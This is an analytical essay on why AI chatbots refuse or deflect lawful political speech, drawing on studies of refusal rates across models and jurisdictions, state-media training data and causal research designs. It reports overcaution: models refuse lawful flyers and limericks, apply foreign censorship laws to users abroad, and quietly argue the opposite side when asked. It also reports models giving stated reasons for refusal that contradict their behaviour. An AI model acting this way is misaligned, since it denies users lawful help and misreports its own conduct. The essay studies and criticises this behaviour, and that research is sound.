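However, the standard can't show whether a particular country's law required a refusal. Article 19 protects a post arguing that Taiwan is a sovereign state, but the Interim Measures probably forbid it. If Alibaba's model refuses to write the post, the refusal fails the human-rights test, though Chinese law may require it. The standard can also allow less speech than domestic law. The First Amendment protects some hateful speech that Article 20 requires governments to ban, so refusing to write it could be consistent with the treaty and still be more restrictive than US law.

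The gap matters less under American law, because nearly all the prompts ask for opinions on public affairs, which the First Amendment protects. Claude's 27 percent refusal rate and GPT-5's 20 percent are therefore close to their rates of over-compliance with US law, though only for a deliberately contentious set of requests. The set contained no unlawful requests, so Grok's perfect score doesn't show whether it can recognise one.

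The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* also ranks six jurisdictions by how well they protect AI-generated speech, with the United States first, followed by the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. The organization's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) warns that EU law encourages companies to restrict lawful political content by penalizing them if they fail to reduce vaguely defined "systemic risk". The test results don't show that effect. The only European model, from Mistral AI, answered more prompts than those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a single company is weak evidence, and the American companies must also follow EU law when they serve European users. None of the eight developers is from Brazil, South Korea or India, so the ranking of those countries can't be checked against local models.

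### Posts that argue the other side

Researchers who choose the topics themselves may choose ones that chatbots are likely to refuse. For *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a companion chapter to the October report, Greene and Shapiro (2025) instead drew 50 headlines at random from those they collected in June 2025 from 30 popular US news sites across the political spectrum. AI models turned these headlines into 264 opinion questions, such as whether the government should preserve $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting.

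Four models then had to answer each question with a yes and with a no, and write a social media post for each side. That produced 1,056 texts per model. GPT-4o classified which side each text took, with 89 percent accuracy when checked against human coders.

None of the four models refused a single request. When asked for a direct answer, they took the requested side more than 90 percent of the time. In the posts, two of them often argued the opposite:

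| Model | Wrong side when asked to argue "yes" | Wrong side when asked to argue "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 22% |

A post that argues for the wrong side is a deflection rather than a refusal. Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, probably don't explain the result. If it had misread one post in ten at random, Gemini's figures would be much higher than 2 and 3 percent.

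Some of the switched posts look political. When asked to argue that China was destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with materials for missile fuel, DeepSeek wrote instead that China strictly follows international law. GPT-4o was asked to argue against free speech on five questions, for example by denying that a professor's suspension over comments on Gaza would infringe academic freedom, and it switched sides on four of them. But when asked to argue that event organisers needn't put safety first, DeepSeek insisted that they should, a switch that no government is likely to have wanted.

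The instructions may have caused some of these errors. The models had to find arguments for answering "no", then turn them into a post that did not answer or repeat the question, and a model could lose track of which side it was arguing. The task was possible, since Gemini and Grok managed it. Greene and Shapiro sent each prompt only once and recommend testing other wordings, which would help distinguish confusion from reluctance.

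These models refused nothing, whereas the main October test found refusal rates of 20 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The main test used more contentious topics and a newer OpenAI model, and it counted a post arguing for the wrong side as a refusal. Some of the responses it counted as refusals may therefore have been the same kind of deflection.

### Results from 2026

The newer results suggest that American models now refuse little ordinary political speech, with exceptions that depend on the country. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused none of the political requests set in foreign democracies. However, the Oversight Board found that models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Refusals also varied by model. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says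 top AI models are stifling political speech*, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for flyers, while Claude, Llama and DeepSeek were among the models responsible for the gap between permissive and restrictive countries.

Some developers still restrict persuasion on extreme topics. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, an improvement on earlier versions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

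### Why refusals fell

Changes in the law can't explain the fall in refusals between January 2024 and September 2025. The First Amendment did not change in that period. Changes to statutes, such as state rules on political deepfakes and the EU's AI Act, mostly added restrictions, which should have increased refusals.

The law may still have contributed to the refusals of 2024. A developer may come to think enforcement is less likely even if the statute stays the same. For example, a company whose chatbot had written thousands of posts about abortion without prompting a lawsuit might reasonably worry less about being sued. Competition could also have made answering valuable enough to outweigh an unchanged legal risk. The trend rules out only the simplest legal explanation, that the text of the law determines the refusal rate.

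Better training helped reduce refusals, according to the companies. As The Future of Free Speech recounts, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with general information instead of refusing. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests. Meta said refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7 percent in Llama 3.3 to under 2 percent in Llama 4. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method meant to replace many outright refusals with a safe answer.

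The results on extreme persuasion support this explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models became more likely to write controversial posts and less likely to promote atrocities when asked, as expected if they had learned to distinguish the two. Google seems more likely to have simply loosened its models' restrictions, although the two studies tested different versions of Gemini.

Better training explains how companies reduced refusals, but not why they wanted to. Criticism and competition are likely motives, and the best evidence comes from xAI, which advertises its openness. SpeechMap, an open research project, tests whether models will write contentious speech and ranks the companies. After it published low scores for Grok 4 Fast, xAI changed the model's system prompt and asked for a retest. SpeechMap reports that one version's score rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent and the other's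 from 77.9 to 97.9 percent. xAI was responding to the low scores, not to a legal requirement. Mistral AI later took first place with 98.1 percent, just ahead of Grok 4 at 98 percent.

Gizmodo's 2024 test, *We Tested AI Censorship*, found that Gemini declined 10 of 20 sensitive questions, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined three each and Grok declined none. The result made Google look worse than its competitors when it was already being ridiculed for Gemini's historical images. Such comparisons apparently changed xAI's decisions, but nobody has shown that they changed Google's.

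Political pressure is harder to assess. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put those principles into their contracts. The order governs what the government buys, not what chatbots may tell the public, but it could still affect public chatbots because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for its government customers.

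The dates suggest the order wasn't the main cause. The average for the three companies had reached 74 percent by April 2025, so about three-quarters of the rise to 81 percent came before Trump signed the order. The procurement guidance came after all three tests. Companies may still have acted early because they expected pressure from the new administration. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics shifted in Washington. That is some evidence against this explanation, but the quizzes measure which side a chatbot favours, and a model can refuse less without changing sides.

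Political pressure for neutrality may not reduce refusals. A developer can satisfy a demand for neutrality by making its model write posts for both sides of the abortion debate or for neither. When officials object to particular answers, they give companies a reason to refuse both sides. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from several AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The safest way for companies to avoid another such demand is to have their chatbots decline to rank presidents.

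Legal experts told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position (*The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, 2025). In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association against a New York regulator who pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. FIRE warns that this protection depends on courts treating a chatbot's output as speech. If they don't, it argues, officials could dictate the answers directly instead of pressuring the companies.

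## When models apply restrictive foreign laws to users elsewhere

A person in Brisbane may lawfully hand out a flyer attacking the King of Thailand. A chatbot that refuses to write the flyer because of Thailand's lèse-majesté laws restricts a user those laws don't bind.

Here the difficulty is deciding whom the law covers, whereas with most of the Chinese refusals it was deciding how much content the law covers. The refusal may match Thai law exactly, which would make it compliance if the baseline is Thai law but over-compliance if the baseline is Australian law. The closest parallel in Verdier's account of sanctions is a bank that obeys a country whose laws don't apply to it.

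Applying a foreign law to users elsewhere also protects the developer less than other kinds of over-restriction do. A company with customers in Thailand has reason to worry about what its chatbot writes there, but refusing the same request in Australia does little to reduce that risk. Thailand could claim that its law covers insults made abroad, but it would struggle to enforce that law against someone who stays in Australia.

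### How the Oversight Board tested for it

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing a leader or government. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or government had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence against the leader or government and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

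The requests covered ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Both groups include monarchies, so the Board could compare monarchs with and without legal protection from criticism.

For each jurisdiction, the Board used four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It sent every request five times, for a total of 14,000, and had 13,524 responses after technical failures. It sent all the requests in English, through APIs, from an Australian internet address. It switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters and used a system prompt to tell the model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

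The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral, so the Board's refusal rates include deflections. Software classified most of the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample of 390 responses.

### Flyers and poems

Models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks criticising governments in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14 percent for permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45 percent for China alone. Australian law allows people to criticise foreign governments, so the 34 percent figure is close to an over-compliance rate there, though it covers only two narrow kinds of request.

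After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for the others (confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but five jurisdictions in each group are too few to measure it precisely.

The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
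|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused almost as many requests about restrictive jurisdictions as Gemini 3 Pro did, but it refused just as many about permissive jurisdictions as about restrictive ones. Its caution seems to apply to political material in general, regardless of foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals depended almost entirely on the country. Claude Opus 4, which isn't in the table, combined high general caution with other differences between countries. It refused 47.5 percent of requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and far more about Taiwan.

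I have left out Gemini 3 Flash because the Board's report gives incompatible figures for it. According to the text, it refused none of these requests, but a table comparing Taiwan with other permissive jurisdictions shows that it refused 25 percent of those about Taiwan. The table's row labels are probably misplaced. The row labelled Gemini 3 Flash gives a combined rate of about 7 percent for the five permissive jurisdictions, which matches the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3. Five other rows seem mislabelled too, but those for Claude, Llama and Grok agree with the text.

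Nearly all the models that refused any requests refused flyers more often than limericks. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models refuse more often when asked to organise people, but the wording of the flyer prompt suggests another explanation.

The prompt began by saying there was a protest in the jurisdiction concerned, so a flyer about the Thai king was meant for a protest in Thailand, where it could get someone imprisoned. None of the prompts mentioned Australia, and the model had no information about the user's location unless the cloud service passed on the user's IP address. It may have responded as if the user were a protester in Bangkok, who would be subject to Thai law.

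The Board suggests that models might not help people in Brisbane demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker because the Board didn't ask for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The limerick prompt didn't mention a protest, so refusals to write limericks are better evidence that restrictions on content about a leader also apply to users in other countries. Adding the user's location to half of the prompts would test this directly.

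### Opinions and violence

A restrictive legal environment didn't make the models less willing to give opinions; they refused 41 percent of these requests for both groups of jurisdictions. Most models were consistent whichever country the question concerned. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost always answered, while Claude Opus 4 usually declined. The Board attributes this mostly to developers' choices, such as Anthropic's stated aim of making Claude politically even-handed.

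The averages are equal partly because two models differed in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more opinion questions about permissive jurisdictions, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more about restrictive ones. The uncertainty is also large enough that there could be a moderate difference in either direction. Still, if the models simply avoided anything to do with repressive governments, they should have refused more opinion questions about them too. The models showed extra caution when a user wanted something to distribute or recite.

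The models refused 94 percent of requests involving violence against permissive governments and 92 percent of those involving violence against restrictive ones. Refusals were already so common for permissive countries that restrictive laws could raise the rate only slightly. Grok 4 Fast was the exception. It wrote every critical flyer, but when requests involved violence, it refused 61 percent of those about permissive jurisdictions and 89 percent of those about restrictive ones.

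When models answered, their opinions did differ by type of government. They were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually on human rights grounds, yet it tended to advise against protesting.

Concern for the user's safety could explain this. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 (57 percent) came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12 percent) for permissive jurisdictions. Safety doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's answers, though. DeepSeek-V3 took the government's side in all 60 of its opinions about China, including on whether leaders had done a good job. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its opinions about China and 2 percent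 of those about Turkey.

None of this counts as refusal, since the user asked for a yes or a no and got one.

### Reasons that don't match the behaviour

The Board also reported how three models responded to requests for five flyers about named leaders. The table shows how many flyers each model produced.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
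| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | – | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about Erdogan on the grounds that it didn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro's stated reason for refusing a flyer about Xi was that it didn't produce content attacking specific world leaders, although it had produced every flyer requested about six others.

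Other refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned lèse-majesté or criminal penalties for almost every request about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Llama 4 Maverick produced warnings that criticising leaders could be illegal in places including China. DeepSeek-V3's refusal to write a flyer against the Saudi government cited possible violations of Saudi law, along with safety and interference in sovereign states.

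These explanations don't establish that the models were applying foreign law. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces the rest of its answer, by generating text that fits, and it has no reliable access to how its developer trained it. Writing about the Thai king often mentions lèse-majesté, so a model could easily bring up the law whatever caused the refusal. The user might see the same sentence whether Google trained Gemini to respect such laws or Gemini learned only that the subject is dangerous.

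Behaviour can at least rule out some stated reasons. Gemini and Llama wrote all the flyers about Erdogan, even though Turkey also enforces laws against criticising leaders. If the models consistently followed such local laws, they should have refused at least some of those flyers.

### Taiwan and Turkey

Restrictive laws don't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political criticism well, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, rather than a rate like Japan's or Chile's. CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* lists China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the top four, so Turkey ranked below Taiwan.

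The difference was largest in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5 percent of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5 and 7.5 percent. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group. Each model received only eight different prompts for critical material about Taiwan, each sent five times, so the exact percentages could easily change with other wording, but a jump from 7.5 to 47.5 percent is hard to dismiss.

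Neither Taiwan's law nor China's explains why Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five requests for a flyer attacking Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. China's rules protect the Communist Party and its claim to Taiwan, but not Lai, whom Beijing denounces as a separatist. Chinese officials would be unlikely to object to such a flyer.

I suspect the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, regardless of what the user wanted to say about it. The filters on Chinese websites make a similar mistake when they block an answer because it contains Xi Jinping's name. If so, sensitivity may also explain some of the refusals about China, but there it is much harder to separate from the effect of the law because both lead to refusals.

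Turkey is the opposite case, with strict laws but fewer refusals. The overall pattern still holds, since the four jurisdictions with the most refusals all have restrictive laws. But the two cases suggest that the models were responding to something that often accompanies such laws, such as danger to protesters or a topic's reputation for being sensitive, at least as much as to the laws themselves.

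### How far the results extend

The main result comes from two prompt templates, both in English. The Board didn't test how the models respond to users inside the restrictive countries, so its figures can't show whether someone in Bangkok gets more refusals than someone in Brisbane. It also didn't test the companies' own apps. Telling the models to follow instructions exactly may have made them more willing to comply than they would be in an ordinary product.

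The Board also tested older models. Its "Claude Sonnet 4" is Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and its "Claude Opus 4" is Opus 4.1, from August 2025. The Board warns that its findings may not apply to later versions. But Liu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with newer American models, so the gap probably persisted after the next release.

The Oversight Board says Meta funds it through an independent trust and had no role in the study. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had one of the wider gaps in the results.

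### What the developers said

The companies have said little about the study. They did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, which reported its release (*AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*). In August, Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

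OpenAI and Anthropic did answer the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI pointed to its published policy that models should take an objective view by default and never avoid a topic only because it is sensitive or controversial, according to *Do amerických AI modelů proniká čínská cenzura* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Anthropic said that it works hard to keep Claude's answers balanced. It also said that its latest models had made major progress in reducing excessive refusals, according to *中國式審查正滲入美國AI模型 相關公司改善意願低* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Meta again declined to comment, and Google again didn't respond.

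Neither answer explains why a model would criticise one head of state and not another. Anthropic's reply is relevant to the size of the problem, since a model that refuses less overall may also have a smaller gap between countries. But fewer refusals don't always mean a smaller gap. Gemini 3 Pro refused almost nothing about permissive jurisdictions and still had a gap of 29 points.

Nicolas Suzor, the Australian law professor who led the study, has given slightly different accounts of the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, he says that nobody knows exactly why the gap exists and that inadequate checks by companies could explain much of it without deliberate censorship. In the *Journal* article, as summarised by Hospodářské noviny, he attributed the gap mainly to a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison, and to a lack of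 attention to inconsistent answers. He has since met staff from several leading American AI companies and doubts that the companies will change, according to 聯合新聞網.

The safety explanation fits the flyer prompts, which placed the protest inside the restrictive country. It fits the limericks less well, because nothing in that prompt suggested the user was in danger. If the purpose is to protect users, a developer would do better to find out where the user is, or to have the model write the flyer with a warning about the risk.

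### Blocking by location

Social media companies faced this problem years before chatbot developers did. One solution is geo-blocking, in which a platform hides a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A post hidden from users in Thailand, for example, can stay visible in Australia. The Oversight Board describes this as a less restrictive way to comply with laws that fall short of human-rights standards.

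Filtering by location can block far fewer lawful requests than training a model to refuse everywhere. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 requests for satire about the Thai king, 10 from Thailand and 90 from countries where such satire is lawful. A refusal learned in training blocks all 100. A filter that checks the user's location could block only the 10 from Thailand, while giving the developer much the same protection from Thai authorities.

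To limit a restriction to users in one country, a developer has to put it in a filter or in instructions that the service adds for those users, not in the model's weights. Services can already vary by country, as Google's AI Mode did when testers asked it from different places about elections. But the Chinese chatbot services that Ablove and colleagues tested did not vary their restrictions by country.

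AI developers have more difficulty establishing a user's location than social networks do. Many people use models through other companies' products, in which case the developer may see only the address of that company's server. That company would have to apply the block itself or pass on the user's location. Anyone can also run an open-weight model such as Llama on their own computer, where the developer can't see who is using it or where. And, as on social media, a user in Thailand can hide their location by using a foreign internet address.

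A platform can control where people read a post, but a model's developer loses control of the text once the user copies it. A flyer written in Brisbane can be on a wall in Bangkok the next day, so a developer that fears being blamed for it may not feel safe blocking such requests only from users in Thailand. That fear is a poor reason to refuse to write a limerick that a student in Brisbane wants to read to friends.

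## Separating fear of the law from other causes of refusal

A model may refuse to write a flyer against a king because its developer feared prosecution, bad publicity or harm to the user. The developer may also never have made a decision about kings. The refusal looks the same in each case, so researchers have to find situations where these causes would lead to different behaviour.

### What each cause predicts

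| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear of the law | Restrictions change when the law or its enforcement changes |
| Training data shaped by censorship | Restrictions and official phrases are strongest in the language of the censored press, even in models built abroad |
| Safety training that spreads to similar-looking requests | The model refuses whatever resembles the harmful requests in its training, whichever country is involved |
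| Concern for reputation | Restrictions follow public criticism and fall on answers that would embarrass the company |
| Concern for users' safety | The model holds back most when the user could be punished |
| Inability to draw the distinction | The model also makes mistakes when asked only to classify requests |

Inability is the easiest cause to test. The classification test by Liu and colleagues showed that three of the four Chinese models weren't refusing criticism merely because they misclassified it as organising.

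The Chinese models refused far more requests for petitions in Chengdu than for petitions in Paris. If their safety training had spread to everything that sounds like unrest, they should have refused both about as often. But a developer that feared the regulator might have trained its model on a few hundred refusals about China, from which the model learned to avoid Chinese politics in general. Fear of the law would then explain why the developer included those examples, while most of the refusals would come from the model generalizing from them. Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't separate caution about unclear rules from the spread of safety training or the effects of training data.

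The American models in that experiment provide some evidence of concern for users. Nearly all their refusals involved China, and the published regression estimates imply a clear order. The models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise people against the Chinese government, about a quarter of requests to organise people in support of it, and almost no requests to write alone. A developer that wanted to keep users out of prison would produce roughly this order. (So would a model that had merely learned from news reports that protest in China is dangerous.)

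The Chinese models, by contrast, also refused many requests to write alone in support of a Chinese policy. A citizen who praises the government's pension plan is in little danger, so concern for users doesn't explain those refusals.

Concern for reputation is harder to separate from fear of the law, because officials often notice an answer only after it becomes public. The best cases for telling the two apart are those in which the law treats two answers alike but a chatbot will give only one. In 2024, for example, some chatbots would argue against an abortion ban but not for one.

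How firmly a model refuses might also indicate its developer's motive. On a separate set of political requests, Liu and colleagues used software to reword whatever a model had refused, and the reworded versions obtained help with 74.5 percent of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. This could mean that the developers mainly wanted to pass an official test, which would give them little reason to block reworded requests. But developers that wanted to prevent the requested activity and lacked the skill would get the same result, so this is weak evidence either way.

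### State media in the training data

A model can pick up a government's point of view before its developer decides anything about politics. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this process from Chinese newspapers to the answers of American chatbots.

They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and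 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still train its model on most of this text. A match only shows shared wording, though, so the count may include pages that quoted an official article to criticise it.

American developers don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first 10 words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX, so they had probably seen the state media phrases in training.

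To find out how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted articles and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date. They trained a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave all the versions the same kind of English-language training in how to answer users.

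After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two versions moved in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy.

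The model in this experiment learned to predict official prose and then used that prose in its answers, although nobody rewarded it for pleasing a government or gave it a political rule. In the same way, a commercial model could come to sound as if it were obeying Chinese law. Kimi, for example, told a user that Chinese citizens may express opinions in accordance with the law. Such training makes sentences like this more likely, even if nobody at Moonshot AI ever discussed petitions.

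The pattern also appears in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. A test covering 37 countries found that in countries with less press freedom, models gave more favourable answers in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in different languages may also hold different views.

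The main limitation of Waight and colleagues' study for explaining refusals is that it measured how favourable the answers were, not how often models declined to answer. Their results therefore explain official slogans and missing facts better than they explain refusals. Also, if Chinese text were the main cause of refusals, the contrast between requests about China and requests about other countries should be greater in Chinese, but Liu and colleagues found that, for outright refusals, it was much greater in English.

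The small difference between languages that Pan and Xu found also counts against training data as the main cause. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because further training Llama in Chinese also changed its answers in English. Their comparison with less sensitive topics doesn't distinguish censored training data from developer caution either. Censors remove text on the same subjects that a cautious developer would avoid, so both explanations predict fewer refusals on less sensitive topics.

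Training data and fear of the law can also be parts of one explanation, because a developer may filter its data to comply with the Chinese standard. A developer that uses web text that censors have already filtered isn't making a compliance decision, but the two developers' models may be hard to tell apart.

### Research designs and their assumptions

To show that a law caused a restriction, researchers need to estimate what the model would have done without that law. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares developers covered by a new law with developers it doesn't cover. If Y is the over-compliance rate, T the group covered by the law and C the comparison group, then

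effect = (Y<sub>T, after</sub> − Y<sub>T, before</sub>) − (Y<sub>C, after</sub> − Y<sub>C, before</sub>).

Suppose a country passes a strict defamation law, and the refusal rate for chatbots sold there rises from 20 to 26 percent. Over the same period, the rate for similar chatbots sold elsewhere falls from 18 to 12 percent because training has improved. The estimated effect of the law is 6 − (−6) = 12 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the first group would have estimated it at 6 points, half as much.

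This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the law. They can also repeat the calculation with a false date for the law, which should show no effect.

The assumption is hard to satisfy for chatbots because there are few developers and a new release changes many things at once. A company that sells one model everywhere may also become more cautious in the comparison countries, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. If companies react while legislators are still debating, the data from before the law already include part of its effect.

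Researchers can test the same model in different markets instead of waiting for a new law. They have to assume that the law is the only relevant difference between the markets, although companies also adapt their products to local tastes and politics. Finding no difference in refusals doesn't rule out fear of the law. The Chinese services that blocked the same questions from Singapore as from elsewhere may have feared their regulator and not built a separate version for foreigners.

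If the versions and settings are the same, comparing a downloaded copy of an open-weight model with the hosted service can show whether a restriction comes from the weights or from the service, but not why it exists. Fear of the law may also have shaped the weights, and the comparison would miss that effect because both copies share them.

Liu and colleagues used Chinese and foreign versions of their requests. These versions differ in the law that applies, the danger to the user, and what the training data contains. A better comparison would use two requests about the same country and subject. For example, some countries ban campaigning on the day before an election, so a researcher could request a campaign leaflet for that day and an identical one for a week earlier. This assumes that only the legal status of the leaflets differs. If the model refused both, fear of the law could still be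 the reason, because a developer that over-complies would block the lawful leaflet too.

If a regulator unexpectedly punishes one developer while the text of the law stays the same, researchers can also check whether other developers become more cautious. They have to assume that nothing else changed at the same time and that the regulator didn't choose its target because of a trend already under way. The Chinese regulator's 2024 review of models from Moonshot and other companies may be a poor test, since officials may have chosen those companies because their models were popular or caused concern.

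Only internal documents and interviews can show a motive directly. They are useful if the documents are reasonably complete and the interviewees have no strong reason to blame the regulator for their own choices. A public document on the 2025 "Clear and Bright" campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, comes fairly close to this kind of evidence because it names companies and describes changes they made under official pressure. The Chinese regulator reported that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web text. It also credited companies such as 360 with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. However, the regulator had an interest in reporting success, and the document doesn't show whether the changes removed lawful answers.

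### Models released before and after August 2023

Pan and Xu also compared models by release date, because China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before that date, refused 10 percent of the questions asked in Chinese. The three later Chinese models refused 43 percent on average, while American models' refusal rates changed little. These figures suggest an effect of about 33 percentage points.

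That estimate deserves little weight. The earlier and later models come from different companies, so any lasting difference between ChatGLM's developer and the others is counted as an effect of the law. Such differences can be large. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot, both later models, differ by 28 points, more than the 22 points between Ernie Bot and ChatGLM. Even if the law had no effect, ChatGLM would have the lowest rate of the four Chinese models one time in four, assuming each was equally likely to have it.

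Pan and Xu mention ChatGLM's academic origins as another possible reason for its lower rate. They say the comparison suggests regulatory influence but can't establish it. Their other measures give mixed support. ChatGLM gave the longest answers of the Chinese models, as one would expect from a less restricted model, but BaiChuan, released after the rules took effect, had the same low share of completely inaccurate answers.

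Even before August 2023, Chinese internet companies had to remove forbidden content, so a developer could have trained its model cautiously before any rule mentioned generative AI. The before-and-after comparison can at most measure the effect of the legal pressure that the Interim Measures added.

A better version would test several releases from each company, before and after the date, with the same questions and settings. Researchers can do this for old models whose weights are still available, but not for hosted models that the companies have withdrawn.

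### What happened under Germany's NetzDG

Studies of social media provide stronger causal evidence, especially those of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). From January 2018, the law required platforms with more than two million German users to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and generally gave them a week for less obvious cases. Fines could reach €50 million, and critics predicted that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid them.

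Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared followers of Germany's right-wing AfD party with followers of a similar Austrian party, the FPÖ. They collected about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019 and used software to score how hateful each was. The average scores for attacks on people's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the formula works with real data:

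| Users | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Germany | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| In Austria and elsewhere | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The raw estimate is −0.03 − 0.06 = −0.09. Two-thirds of it comes from the increase outside Germany, so it depends heavily on the assumption that German tweets would also have become more hateful without the law. After Andres and Slivko allowed for differences between users, months and account ages, the estimate shrank to −0.03. The two groups had moved in similar ways before the law, and a test with a false start date of January 2017 found no effect. These checks make the smaller estimate fairly credible.

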